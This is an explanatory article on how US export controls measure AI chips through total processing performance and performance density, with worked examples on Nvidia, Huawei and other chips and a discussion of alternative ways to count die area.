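# How to measure AI chips for export control: performance density and its alternatives

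## How do US export rules measure an AI chip, and why do they divide by area?

Export controls are laws that require a company to get a government licence before it sends certain goods, software or know-how abroad. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Department of Commerce, writes and enforces the controls on goods with both civilian and military uses. Since October 2022 these controls have covered the chips that train and run large AI systems, and their main target is China. BIS says it wants to limit Chinese access to the computing power behind the most capable AI models because these models could help an adversary design weapons and conduct cyber attacks.

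A licence rule needs a test that an exporter can apply to a product before shipping it. The label "AI chip" is too vague for this, since the same processor may render video games, simulate the weather and train a language model. BIS therefore defines the chips by numbers, in entry 3A090 of its control list. For data-centre chips, it uses two measures: how much arithmetic the chip can do per second, and how much it can do per second for each square millimetre of silicon. BIS added the second measure, called performance density, in October 2023.

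### Inside an AI chip

A factory prints circuits onto a round silicon wafer and then cuts the wafer into rectangles called dies. The package is the finished component sold as a chip, and it holds one or more dies. A chiplet is a die designed to work with other dies in the same package. According to Goujon and Kleinhans (2023) in *All In*, a note for the research firm Rhodium Group, the main attraction of chiplets is that small dies waste less of the wafer than large ones, because a random flaw can spoil a whole die. A process node is a generation of manufacturing technology; newer nodes fit more transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing, into the same area. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is stacked memory that sits beside the processor in the package and supplies it with data.

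Most of the processors at issue are graphics processing units (GPUs), which were first built to render images. They suit AI well because its core work is multiplying matrices (grids of numbers), and a GPU does many of those multiplications at once (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026, *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*).

### Total processing performance

The first of the two numbers is total processing performance, or TPP. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) defined it in the technical notes to 3A090:

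TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation, summed over all processing units on the chip

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions. A multiply-accumulate multiplies two numbers and adds a third (D = A × B + C), a step that matrix multiplication repeats many times. The formula includes a 2 because the industry counts each multiply-accumulate as two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Chip makers' datasheets already count this way when they quote TOPS (trillions of operations per second) or TFLOPS (the same for floating-point numbers, which have a movable decimal point). For ordinary datasheet figures, the formula therefore simplifies to TOPS or TFLOPS multiplied by bit length.

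Bit length is the number of binary digits a chip uses for each number it multiplies. Shorter numbers are less exact, but Del Sozzo and colleagues note that 16-bit arithmetic runs faster than 32-bit arithmetic, needs less silicon and uses half the memory. A chip that does 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits may well do 600 trillion at 8 bits. Counting only operations would give that chip two different scores, but its TPP is the same in both cases because halving the bits while doubling the speed leaves the product unchanged: 300 × 16 = 4,800, and 600 × 8 = 4,800. The rule contains this example, and 4,800 is its highest threshold.

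On real chips, speed does not always rise in exact proportion as bit length falls, so the exporter has to use the bit length that yields the highest TPP. If the two inputs to a multiplication differ in length, the longer one counts. The rule uses the chip's speed on dense matrices, where it skips no work, so the higher speeds Nvidia advertises for sparse matrices do not count. Its recent GPUs reach those speeds by skipping work when at least two of every four values are zero.

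TPP is based on a chip's theoretical maximum performance, which the Bureau of Industry and Security assumes is the highest value the manufacturer claims in its published material. This makes TPP easy to look up, but it doesn't measure how fast the chip runs on real work.

### Why BIS brought in area

The October 2022 rule restricted a chip only if it reached both a performance threshold equivalent to a TPP of 4,800 and an interconnect speed of 600 gigabytes per second to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which matched the performance of its restricted chips but had slower interconnects. A year later, BIS concluded that such chips could train AI models nearly as well as the restricted ones, so it replaced the interconnect threshold with one for performance density.

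Dropping the interconnect test was enough to catch the A800 and H800, since both score above 4,800. According to the text of the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security added the density threshold to stop buyers from "simply purchasing a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips" that together would equal a restricted one. *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), the bureau's press release for the package, also presents the threshold as a guard against future workarounds.

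Nvidia's A100, a data-centre GPU from 2020, has a TPP of 4,992 and a die of 826 mm². Suppose Nvidia redesigned it as two separate chips, each with half the circuits. Each would have a TPP of 2,496, far below the 4,800 threshold, but a customer could get the same total performance by buying twice as many. A limit on performance per chip would not prevent this. Dividing by area addresses the problem because each chip would also have half the silicon, 413 mm², so its performance density would be the same as the A100's.

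The rule already covered a cruder version of the trick. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University notes that exporters must add up performance at the highest level of integration, up to and including a circuit board. Several chiplets in one package, or several packages on one board, therefore count as one item. The density measure covers chips that a buyer orders separately and joins later.

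Performance density is TPP divided by what the rule calls applicable die area. The Bureau of Industry and Security measures this area in square millimetres and counts "all die area of logic dies" made on a process node "that uses a non-planar transistor architecture". Logic dies are the ones that compute rather than only store data. In a non-planar transistor, part of the structure stands up from the silicon surface instead of lying flat, which allows tighter packing and better control of the current. CSET puts the changeover at about the 16-nanometre node, so in practice the definition leaves out silicon from older production lines. Without the non-planar condition, a designer could lower a chip's performance density by adding a large, cheap piece of older silicon to the package.

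According to CSET, an official clarified at a November 2023 briefing that the whole area of a logic die counts, including its caches (small, fast memories built into the processor). The official also said that separate memory stacks such as HBM do not count, even when they share the package.

### The thresholds

Paragraphs a and b of 3A090 combine the two numbers as follows. A chip falls under a paragraph if it meets either of the conditions listed for that paragraph.

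| Line | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| a.1 | 4,800 or more | any |
| a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| b.1 | 2,400 or more, but below 4,800 | 1.6 or more, but below 5.92 |
| b.2 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 or more, but below 5.92 |

Paragraph a covers the chips that worry BIS most. Under the 2023 rule, an exporter needed a licence to send them to China, and BIS would refuse it by default. Paragraph b covers weaker data-centre chips that a well-funded developer could still use to train large models. BIS created a licence exception for these, called Notified Advanced Computing. The exporter notifies BIS before shipping to China, and BIS has 25 days to decide whether the sale may go ahead. Line b.2 has no upper limit on TPP, so a chip can fit both a.1 and b.2. Paragraph a then takes precedence, because data-centre chips that meet it can't use the exception. Paragraph c covers HBM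 sold on its own.

Since density is TPP divided by area, each density limit sets a minimum die area for a given TPP. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 1,600 avoids both paragraphs only if its applicable die area is more than 500 mm² (1,600 ÷ 3.2). That minimum rises to 750 mm² as TPP approaches 2,400. At 2,400 the stricter limit of 1.6 in line b.1 applies, and the minimum jumps to more than 1,500 mm², almost twice the size of the A100's die. Chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more are controlled whatever their area. A company that wants to sell a single-die chip to Chinese data centres without any paperwork would therefore aim for a large die with a TPP slightly under 2,400.

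By the same arithmetic, the 5.92 limit extends the controls only to chips with a die area below 811 mm². On a die of 811 mm² or more, a chip that reaches a density of 5.92 also has a TPP of at least 4,800, so a.1 already covers it. This fits the agency's aim of stopping small chips from substituting for big ones.

The density test only partly prevents this kind of splitting. If Nvidia cut the imaginary A100 into thirds, each piece would have a TPP of 1,664 and a.2 would still cover it. Quarters would each have a TPP of 1,248, and density no longer matters below 1,600. The H100, Nvidia's much faster successor to the A100, would have to be cut into ten pieces to get each one below that floor. Every further cut means more packages to build and more links to run between them, so splitting gets less attractive as the chip gets more powerful. The test also doesn't stop a buyer from combining many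 low-density chips, but the buyer would need more silicon, and usually more electricity and money, for the same total performance.

These rules apply to chips designed or marketed for data centres. For other chips, density doesn't matter. Those with a TPP below 4,800 fall outside 3A090. Those at 4,800 or more fall inside it, but the exporter can use the notification procedure even if a data-centre chip with the same numbers would fall under paragraph a. This exemption exists mainly for gaming chips. According to CSET, officials and compliance lawyers decide whether a chip is for data centres by checking whether it has features that only a data centre would want, such as a socket for very fast connections, and whether the maker promotes it for data centres in press releases or datasheets. Two chips with identical silicon could therefore be treated differently because of how their makers describe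 them.

BIS has since changed who may buy these chips more than how it measures them. Del Sozzo and colleagues list the same limits for paragraphs a and b in the January 2025 version. A year later, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips bound for China and Macau. The latest rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and concerns foreign data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule still identifies the hardware by reference to 3A090, and its own threshold is a sum of TPP over many chips.

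### Three Nvidia chips

Goujon and Kleinhans give the A100 a TPP of 4,992, which is 312 trillion operations per second multiplied by 16 bits. Dividing by its area of 826 mm² gives a density of 6.04. The A100 exceeds the a.1 limit by 4% and the a.2 density limit by 2%. These small margins suggest that BIS used the A100 as its reference and set both limits just below it, although BIS does not state this in the rule.

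The H100 has a TPP of 15,832, or 1,979 trillion operations per second at 8 bits. Its density of 19.45 implies a die of 814 mm², slightly smaller than the A100's. The H100 exceeds both limits more than threefold. Nvidia achieved the gain over the A100 in one generation without a larger die, through a newer process node and a new design.

The H20 belongs to the same generation as the H100, but Nvidia made it mainly for export under the 2023 limits. Its TPP can be calculated from two ratios in Del Sozzo and colleagues' comparison, which puts Nvidia's B300, the highest-scoring chip available in the United States, at 3.54 times the H200 and 23.6 times the H20. The H200 has the same processing performance as the H100, so the B300's TPP is about 56,000 and the H20's is about 2,370. Rounding in the ratios could shift the H20's figure by about ten either way, but it would still be below 2,400. If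 the H20 has a full-size die like the H100's, its density is about 2.9. Its legal status also suggests a large die, because at a TPP of 2,370, any die smaller than about 740 mm² would have pushed the density to 3.2 and brought the chip under b.2.

| Chip | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Performance density | Result for a data-centre chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.04 | Over a.1 and a.2 |
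| H100 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.45 | Over a.1 and a.2 |
| H20 | about 2,370 | 814, if the same as the H100 | about 2.9 | Under b.1 on TPP, under b.2 on density |

The H20 is almost exactly what a designer using the minimum-size arithmetic would build, with a large die and a TPP about 1% below the 2,400 line. It scores less than a sixth as high as the H100 on both measures, and a buyer would need seven H20s to match one H100 in TPP.

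### Over-inclusion and under-inclusion

A measure of this kind can catch chips that the policy does not target (over-inclusion), which hurts sellers and harmless buyers without improving security, or miss chips that the policy does target (under-inclusion). Lowering a single threshold catches more of the targeted chips but also more harmless ones, and raising it does the reverse.

In CSET's reading, BIS wanted the 2023 rule to have a TPP limit of 1,600, and used density as a rough sign of how advanced a chip is to exclude chips it did not want to restrict. A limit of 4,800 alone would have missed chips that a buyer could use in larger numbers, such as Google's TPUv4. Goujon and Kleinhans give the TPUv4 a TPP of 4,400 and a density of 7.81, which is higher than the A100's. But a limit of 1,600 alone would have caught gaming chips and discontinued data-centre chips that the government had no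 wish to restrict, such as Nvidia's V100 from 2017, which has a TPP of 2,000 and a density of 2.45. With the density test added, the rule restricts the TPUv4 under a.2 but not the V100. This is an outside interpretation and goes further than the reason BIS gave, but it better explains the density limits of 1.6 and 3.2, which have little to do with splitting up powerful chips.

The harm from either error depends partly on how easily designers can avoid a threshold and whether companies can check a chip against it. If designers can easily build a useful chip just under the threshold, under-inclusion will grow over time, whatever the threshold caught when BIS set it. An exporter with a finished product can read the TPP off a datasheet and measure the die. But CSET reports that foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs, had no technology for working out TPP or density from a customer's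 design files and relied mostly on what the customer told them.

Two chips can have similar performance densities without being equally advanced. The V100 has a TPP of 2,000 and a density of 2.45, while the H20 has a TPP of about 2,370 and a density of 2.9. Both fall outside 3A090, but the V100 is a 2017 design running at full strength, and the H20 is from the H100's generation, with its performance limited by Nvidia to fit the rule.

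## How do chip design and production change performance density?

Performance density rises when a company gets more arithmetic out of the same silicon and falls when it adds silicon that does no arithmetic. Some changes come from better technology, while others come from manufacturing defects, the mix of jobs a chip has to do, or an effort to stay below a legal limit.

### Newer nodes and better designs

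A circuit takes up less area on a newer process node, so its performance density rises even if nothing else about it changes. Companies usually change the design along with the node, which makes the effect hard to isolate. Ahmad and Wagner (2026) came close to isolating it in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, when they took apart the Kirin 9030, a phone processor that Huawei designed and the Chinese foundry SMIC made. One type of processor core in it is almost unchanged from the previous model, but SMIC made it on its newer N+3 process instead of N+2. Each core shrank by about 22%, which raises performance density by about 28% if the core does the same work. Ahmad and Wagner attribute most of the shrinkage to the process and the rest, probably, to a tighter layout.

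A chip's design can affect its performance density more than its process node does. Nvidia's V100, A100 and H100 all have dies of between 810 and 830 mm², yet the H100's density is about eight times the V100's. Each generation used a newer node, but a shrink like SMIC's would explain only a small part of the increase. Del Sozzo and colleagues describe another cause, the Tensor Cores that Nvidia introduced with the V100's generation, which do only matrix arithmetic. Each original Tensor Core performed 64 multiply-accumulates per clock cycle, and later versions perform more because they work on larger matrices.

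Clock speed also counts. Running the same circuits 10% faster raises both TPP and density by 10%.

### Cache and other circuits

TPP counts only arithmetic, but the area includes everything on a logic die. A larger cache therefore lowers a chip's performance density, even though it may speed up real work by keeping data nearby. For example, excluding its private cache, the fastest core in Huawei's Kirin 9030 is 21% smaller than the previous model's. But Huawei doubled the size of that cache, so the core and cache together shrank by only 7.6%. At the same clock speed, the smaller circuits alone would raise density by 27%, but the larger cache reduces that gain to 8%.

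This effect will probably grow. Ahmad and Wagner report that the latest nodes from TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry that makes Nvidia's AI chips, have shrunk cache cells little or not at all, while other circuits have kept shrinking. Suppose a chip is 60% logic and 40% cache by area, and a new node halves the area of the logic but leaves the cache unchanged. The chip then takes up 70% of its old area, and its performance density rises by 43%. If the cache had also halved, performance density would have doubled.

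Chips designed for several purposes also score lower on performance density. Many graphics processors have circuits for textures and for simulating rays of light, and processors for scientific work have units for 64-bit arithmetic. These circuits take up area but add little or nothing to the TPP of a chip that reaches its peak at shorter bit lengths. A regulator who wants to spare gaming chips might welcome their lower score. The lower score for chips with a large cache is harder to justify, since cache is useful for AI too.

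### General-purpose processors

A central processing unit (CPU) is the general-purpose processor that runs most software. In a data centre, one CPU often coordinates four or more AI chips. CSET found that a few CPUs reach the thresholds, even though CPUs devote much of their area to work other than AI calculations. CSET has checked more than 900 AI chip products against the 2023 rule, giving priority to those with a TPP of at least 1,600. It concluded that Tesla's D1 chip and three versions of the Prodigy, a CPU from the start-up Tachyum, may need a full licence for export to China. Another 13 CPUs, all from Intel's Xeon line for data centres, appear to qualify for the notification procedure.

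CPUs have reached these levels because their makers now build matrix units into the cores. Running an AI model on the CPU avoids the delay of moving data to another chip, and the software is easier to write. Alibaba's cloud business, for example, advertises Xeons as an alternative to AI chips for running trained models, according to CSET.

CPU makers rarely publish a figure for TOPS, so CSET calculated most of them itself:

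TOPS = operations per core per clock cycle × number of cores × clock speed in GHz ÷ 1,000

Multiplying by the bit length gives TPP. The rule requires an upper bound, and this result is one because it assumes the chip stays cool and never waits for data. But a CPU has a base clock speed and a higher boost speed, and BIS has not specified which one to use. CSET used the boost speed for all cores running together if the maker published it, and the base speed otherwise.

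The choice of clock speed can determine whether 3A090 covers a CPU. A hypothetical CPU has 64 cores, performs 2,048 8-bit operations per core per cycle, and has 1,000 mm² of applicable die area. At a boost speed of 2.9 GHz, its TPP is about 3,040 and its density 3.04, so line b.1 covers it. At a base speed of 1.9 GHz, its TPP is about 1,990 and its density 1.99, so it falls outside 3A090. CSET could not calculate the density of some products because it could not find their die area.

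BIS probably did not intend to control CPUs. It left general-purpose processors off the list of chip types it meant to cover, but named them in a separate anti-terrorism control that it updated at the same time. CSET doesn't say whether BIS should exempt them. An exemption would give Chinese companies more chips for running AI models, and they could then reserve more of their scarce AI chips for developing new models. If BIS keeps the controls, CSET expects American companies to disable the matrix units in the CPUs they sell to China. It also expects Chinese customers to turn to domestic CPUs because they fear losing access to American ones. Intel earned 27% of its 2023 revenue in China.

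If the controls stay, CSET recommends that BIS explain how to calculate TOPS for a CPU and give foundries a better warning sign. At present, a foundry has to investigate any customer's design that has both HBM and more than 50 billion transistors, but few CPUs use HBM. CSET also recommends that BIS consider restricting licences for ready-made core designs and for instruction sets, the specifications through which software controls a processor. Otherwise, a Chinese company could license these and build its own version of a CPU it cannot buy.

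### Disabled circuits

Chipmakers rarely sell large chips with every circuit switched on. If a flaw falls in one of a chip's many identical processing blocks, the maker can disable that block and still sell the chip. Nvidia's full design for the A100 has 128 such blocks, and the product has 108 switched on. With all 128 running at the product's clock speed, its TPP would be about 5,920 instead of 4,992, and its density 7.2 instead of 6.0. If Nvidia disabled five more blocks on the same silicon, leaving 103, the TPP would be about 4,760 and the density 5.8, which would move the chip from paragraph a to paragraph b.

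Companies also disable working circuits to make slower models. CSET lists the A800, H800, H20, L20, L2 and RTX 4090D as chips that Nvidia made this way for China, and says Intel did the same for versions of its Gaudi 2, Gaudi 3 and Data Center GPU Max. Disabling computing cores lowers performance density, but disabling interconnects doesn't affect it. If the H20 uses the H100's die, Nvidia made its performance density much lower by disabling cores, without reducing the die's area.

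A reduced TPP is only as reliable as the method used to reduce it, because a buyer has a better chance of reversing a software lock than a blown fuse. When Intel disabled a set of AI-related instructions on a line of CPUs in 2021, it first used microcode, which is low-level software in the chip, and later physically fused off the circuits.

Shortly after BIS published the 2023 rule, Patel, Xie and colleagues (2023) predicted in *Wafer Wars* that Nvidia would not be able to get around it with another chip for China, and that the density test would force Nvidia back to roughly the level of the V100. They were nearly right about the numbers, since the H20 scores only a little higher than the V100 on TPP and density. But Nvidia built the chip anyway and gave it fast memory, which neither measure counts. Patel and colleagues also argued that Nvidia could not lower the density with blank silicon,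 because the rule accounts for that. This may be true of a separate blank piece, which has no non-planar transistors. But the rule counts all the area of a logic die, so idle silicon inside the die does lower the density.

### How much silicon a chip needs to stay below the limits

The maximum size of a die limits how much idle silicon it can hold. A lithography machine makes circuits by projecting a pattern onto the wafer, and one exposure covers roughly 858 mm², so an ordinary die can't be larger than that.

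A data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,799, just below the a.1 limit, has a density below 5.92 only if its area is above about 811 mm² (4,799 ÷ 5.92). A single die can be that large only if it fills almost the whole exposure, and even at 858 mm² its density would be 5.6. The exporter would therefore avoid paragraph a but still have to notify BIS under paragraph b. To avoid paragraph b as well, the chip needs a density below 1.6, and so an area above about 2,999 mm² (4,799 ÷ 1.6). That is about three and a half full exposures, so the product would need several dies.

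The table gives the highest TPP a data-centre chip can have without falling under either paragraph, for packages made of full-size dies.

| Dies in the package | Total area (mm²) | Highest TPP outside both paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 858 | 2,399 |
| 2 | 1,716 | 2,745 |
| 3 | 2,574 | 4,118 |
| 4 | 3,432 | 4,799 |

Adding a second die doubles the silicon but raises the permitted TPP by only 14%, because the stricter density limit of 1.6 applies from a TPP of 2,400. A company that wants to avoid all paperwork therefore has little reason to go beyond one die unless it is willing to use three or four. Nvidia has used more than one die per GPU since its Blackwell generation of 2024. Del Sozzo and colleagues attribute this to the limit on exposure size.

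How much extra silicon a chip needs depends on how dense it could have been. At the H100's performance density of 19.45, a chip with a TPP of 4,799 needs only 247 mm². Staying below 5.92 takes 3.3 times as much silicon (811 mm²), and staying below 1.6 takes 12 times as much (2,999 mm²). Ignoring waste at the edges, a standard 300 mm wafer, with an area of about 70,700 mm², has room for 286 chips of the smallest size, 87 of the middle size or 23 of the largest.

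Flaws can make the large chip even more expensive. If they fall at random and average 0.1 per square centimetre (an illustrative rate), the share of dies without a flaw is e^(−0.1 × area in cm²). That is 78% for the 247 mm² die and 44% for the 811 mm² die, so a wafer yields about 223 flawless small chips or 39 flawless large ones. But this comparison overstates the cost for a designer who wants most of the large die to be idle, since the maker can disable the flawed parts. Some dies that are too faulty to sell at full speed may still work as slow chips, and these cost very little extra to make. Once the faulty dies run out, the company has to use good ones and gives up a full-speed chip for every slow one it sells.

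### Chiplets on different nodes

Chiplets let a designer choose a different node for each part of a processor, such as the newest node for arithmetic and an older, cheaper one for cache and connections, which gain less from a new node. AMD's MI450X AI chip combines a die on TSMC's N2 process with a base die on the older N3P.

Circuits take up more area on an older node, so moving cache and connections to a die made on one lowers density somewhat. But if the node is old enough to use planar transistors, the rule doesn't count that die's area, and density rises sharply. Suppose a package has a TPP of 4,000, with 500 mm² of silicon for computing and 300 mm² for cache and connections. If both parts count, its density is 5.0 and it falls under paragraph b. If the designer moves the cache and connections to a planar die, the density is 8.0 and the package falls under paragraph a, although it is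 no faster.

### Huawei's stacked chips

Stacking dies makes the meaning of "area" less clear, because a package with two layers has twice as much silicon area as its footprint.

Huawei has made stacking central to its plans because US export controls cut it off from TSMC in 2020 and prevent Chinese foundries from buying the most advanced lithography machines. In May 2026, Huawei (2026) announced a design method called LogicFolding. The company said the method shortens the wires in a circuit, which makes signals faster and increases transistor density. It expected to use LogicFolding in a phone processor that autumn and to match the transistor density of a 1.4-nanometre process by 2031. The announcement included no measurements.

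He Tingbo, the head of Huawei's chip business, claims in a set of papers, *韬(τ)定律”实现半导体领域新突破* (2026), that LogicFolding increases transistor density by 55% and power efficiency by 41% without a newer process node. Huawei also claims to have reduced "core die area" to 62.5% of the previous generation's, according to TechSoda's *Huawei Discloses Mass-Production Test Data and Roadmaps in "Tau Law V2" Paper*.

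The phone processor went on sale in October 2026 as the Kirin 9050 Pro, and outside analysts have since opened it up. Their measurements, reported by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026), show two stacked dies of the same size, each about 120.65 mm². Ahmad and Wagner give the Kirin 9030 an area of about 140 mm², so the footprint shrank by about 14% while the total silicon grew by 72%. Compared with a related model, the Kirin 9030S, which IT之家 lists at 122 mm², the footprint hardly changed. Neither comparison matches a reduction to 62.5%, though Huawei may have meant the processor cores rather than the whole chip.

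Bùi's *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design* describes another teardown, by the video channel Geekerwan. Most of the chip's computing circuits are on the upper die, and the cache and external connections are on the lower one. Geekerwan identified the upper die as made on SMIC's N+3 process and the lower one on N+2, but neither Huawei nor SMIC has confirmed this. About 80,000 vertical connections pass through the lower die to carry power and signals. The space around them has to stay empty, which takes up about 8% of that die's usable area. Stacking therefore adds some silicon that can't contribute to TPP.

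Huawei's figures for transistor density also depend on how it measures area. It reports an increase from 155 million transistors per square millimetre in the Kirin 9030 Pro to 238 million in the new chip. Ahmad and Wagner point out that Huawei counts the transistors in every layer but divides only by the footprint. With two layers, the new chip averages 119 million transistors per square millimetre of silicon, less than the older chip. Ahmad and Wagner calculate that AMD's MI450X would reach 460 million in 2026 by Huawei's method, compared with Huawei's own target of 295 million for 2031.

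BIS's definition counts die area, not footprint, so a second layer of logic normally lowers the density. But it is hard to decide whether a layer counts as logic. If a data-centre chip had the Kirin's structure, its applicable area could be 121 mm² or 241 mm², depending on how BIS classified the lower die, and the smaller area would give about twice the density. This could soon matter for AI chips, because AMD already stacks its own and TrendForce, a market research firm, reports that Huawei plans to extend LogicFolding to its AI processors, including the Ascend 990 expected around 2030.

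Stacking can also fit 1,716 mm² of silicon into the footprint of one full-size die. A designer could use the extra silicon to keep performance density low, but would have to remove heat from both layers and accept that a flaw in either could ruin the stack. IT之家 reports that the research firm Bernstein named heat and the share of working chips as the remaining problems for mass production.

### Wafer-scale chips

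The American company Cerebras makes a processor that takes up most of a wafer. Its area is 46,225 mm², as large as 54 of the biggest ordinary dies. Some flaws are inevitable on so much silicon, so Cerebras includes spare cores and routes data around any faulty cores. The unused cores still count towards the area.

Density is almost useless for judging the power of a chip this large. If it had only the 2.45 density of the V100, a GPU from 2017, its TPP would still be about 113,000, as much as seven H100s. A density test alone would treat it the same as a single V100. The rule avoids this mistake only because of line a.1, which a chip this size would avoid only if its density were below 0.104.

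### Which differences should matter to a regulator?

High performance density usually means that a chip is advanced and cheap to run for the work it does. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 16-bit performance of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs doubled every 1.43 years, while release prices doubled about every five years and power consumption every 15. Over five years at those rates, performance grows about elevenfold, the price doubles and power use rises by a quarter, so performance per dollar increases five- to sixfold and performance per watt ninefold. Die area hardly changed between the V100 and the H100, so density rose by almost the same factor as performance.

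Differences in cache size, spare blocks and how layers are classified can change performance density by a few per cent to a factor of two. These changes mostly have little to do with what a buyer could do with the chip.

A high score shows that a chip is advanced more reliably than a low score shows that it isn't, because a company can slow a new chip but can't easily reach a density of 6 with an old node and an old design. A slowed chip probably also keeps much of its energy efficiency, since idle circuits use little power.

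A chip can have a high performance density without being powerful. Patel and colleagues were surprised that the rule restricted Nvidia's L4, a small data-centre GPU that they considered well below what even supporters of tough controls wanted to stop. Whether the rule is too broad in this case depends on how many L4s a buyer could obtain and how well they would work together.

The best argument for keeping the density test is that it makes evasion wasteful. A company that spreads its computing over many chips below the TPP limit has to use far more silicon than it needs, and the waste increases as technology improves. Nvidia's B300 has a TPP of about 56,000 on two dies with a combined area of at most 1,716 mm², so its density is at least 32. A company using the same technology would need at least five times as much silicon as the computing requires to get a chip below the 5.92 limit, and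 at least 20 times as much to get below 1.6. While foundries can't meet demand for AI chips, wafers used this way can't go into faster products.

If BIS dropped the density test and kept the TPP limit of 4,800, each new generation of technology would make chips just under the limit smaller and cheaper. At the B300's density, a chip with a TPP of 4,799 would need no more than about 150 mm² of silicon, and one wafer has room for more than 400 chips of that size.

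## Could the density test be repaired by counting chiplets or transistors?

BIS could keep dividing performance by silicon but change how it counts the silicon. Cache, idle circuits and stacking all change a chip's performance density without making it much more or less useful to a buyer, and a better denominator might remove some of this distortion. BIS could be stricter about which dies in a package count towards the area, or it could divide by transistor count instead. It has used transistor counts since January 2025 to help identify AI chips at the factory, before they are packaged.

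### Which silicon counts?

A hypothetical data-centre chip has a TPP of 4,200. Two compute dies of 350 mm² each do all the arithmetic. A 300 mm² input/output die, made on an older node, connects the package to the outside. A 200 mm² cache die sits on top of one of the compute dies. All four dies use non-planar transistors. The chip's density depends on how a regulator adds up the area.

| Counting rule | Area (mm²) | Performance density | Result |
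|---|---|---|---|
| All four dies, summed | 1,200 | 3.5 | Paragraph b |
| Footprint of the silicon | 1,000 | 4.2 | Paragraph b |
| Compute dies only | 700 | 6.0 | Paragraph a |

The density is 71% higher in the last row than in the first, and the chip moves to the stricter paragraph, although the hardware is the same.

The first row follows BIS's present definition if every die counts as non-planar logic. On a real chip, either property could be in doubt. If the input/output die came from a planar process, it would be excluded and the density would be 4.7. If BIS treated the cache die as memory, the density would be 4.2. If both were true, only the compute dies would count and the density would be 6.0. The present definition can therefore produce every result in the table, depending on two facts that a datasheet may not mention. BIS could settle whether a cache die is memory with a sentence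 of guidance. Its existing guidance covers cache inside a logic die and HBM, but not a separate cache die.

Counting more kinds of silicon would make the measure much worse. Many AI chips sit on an interposer, a piece of silicon that carries the wiring between the dies and the memory. Most interposers contain no advanced transistors, so BIS leaves them out. If it counted a 1,500 mm² interposer under the imaginary chip, the density would fall to 1.56 and neither paragraph would cover the chip. Counting memory would distort the figure even more, because four HBM stacks, each with nine layers of 110 mm², contain 3,960 mm² of silicon and would bring the density down to 0.8.

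### Dies, packages and boards

A regulator also has to choose the level at which to measure. If BIS tested each die separately, paragraph a would cover each compute die in the example, which has a TPP of 2,100 and a density of 6.0. But if the designer used three compute dies instead of two, each would have a TPP of 1,400, below the 1,600 floor, and none would be covered. BIS could instead sum performance and area over a whole circuit board, but then a 600 mm² CPU on the same board would reduce the density from 3.5 to 2.3.

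A mixed rule would avoid both problems by using the TPP of the whole package or board but the density of the densest compute die. The three-die version would then have a TPP of 4,200 and a density of 6.0, and adding other dies to the package would make no difference.

The mixed rule has the same weakness as counting only compute dies, because the result depends on how the designer divides the circuits. If the designer moved the cache and input/output circuits onto the two compute dies, each die would measure about 600 mm² and the density would be 3.5 again. The product would perform about as well but cost more, which a company that wanted to sell in China might accept. A company that used chiplets for ordinary commercial reasons would also get a higher score than a competitor that put the same circuits on larger dies.

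Measuring by footprint would affect stacked chips most. If a designer placed one compute die on top of another instead of beside it, the footprint would halve and the density would double, with no change in performance. A footprint rule would stop a company from hiding idle silicon in a second layer, but it would also give a high score to a stack of two mediocre dies, such as a Chinese foundry might make. A regulator who adopted this rule would have to specify the footprint of the silicon, because a designer can enlarge the package very cheaply.

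BIS already uses versions of some of these rules. For processors, it sums the logic dies. For HBM sold on its own, it uses a footprint measure, dividing memory bandwidth by the area of the package or stack, and controls anything above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. BIS does not use the options of counting only compute dies or taking the densest die.

None of these changes would affect the A100 or the H100, because each has a single logic die and all the rules give the same area. BIS could keep its thresholds for such chips. The choice of rule matters more for newer products, which increasingly combine several dies.

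### Weighting area by process node

The present rule counts non-planar silicon in full and excludes planar silicon. A regulator could instead weight each die by how many transistors its node can fit into a given area.

If the compute dies' node fits 120 million transistors per square millimetre, the cache die's node 90 million and the input/output die's node 30 million, then weighting area relative to the compute dies would count the 200 mm² cache die as 150 mm² and the 300 mm² input/output die as 75 mm². The weighted area would be 925 mm² and the performance density 4.5. A designer who padded the package with old silicon would gain little, and the counted area would not jump suddenly between planar and non-planar nodes.

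This version compares each die with the newest node in the same package. BIS could instead compare every die with one fixed node, such as the one Nvidia used for the A100. The measure would then be a transistor count in different units. With the same assumed figures, the package has room for 111 billion transistors (84 billion in the compute dies, 18 billion in the cache and 9 billion in the input/output die). Dividing that by 120 million per square millimetre gives the same 925 mm².

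Either version needs an agreed transistor density for every node. Foundries know their own figures, but they don't all count the same way. Huawei, for example, adds up the layers and divides by the footprint. A regulator could accept a foundry's figure for its own process, as BIS does in its rule to stop Chinese companies from getting AI chips made abroad under false names.

### Huawei's dies from TSMC

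However BIS defines area, a density test works only if someone knows the product's performance. Foundries often ship wafers or bare dies, which another company packages with memory and other dies. At the time of shipping, the foundry may have only the customer's word for how fast the final chip will be.

Huawei took advantage of this. IFP, an American think tank, reported in 2025 that the company had bought more than two million advanced dies from TSMC through shell companies, in violation of US export controls. It used them to make the Ascend 910C, an AI chip that joins two such dies in one package with HBM. The US government was considering fining TSMC $1 billion. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, says the dies reached Huawei through Sophgo, a chip designer, and Bitmain, a related company, and blames TSMC for not checking carefully enough who its final customers were.

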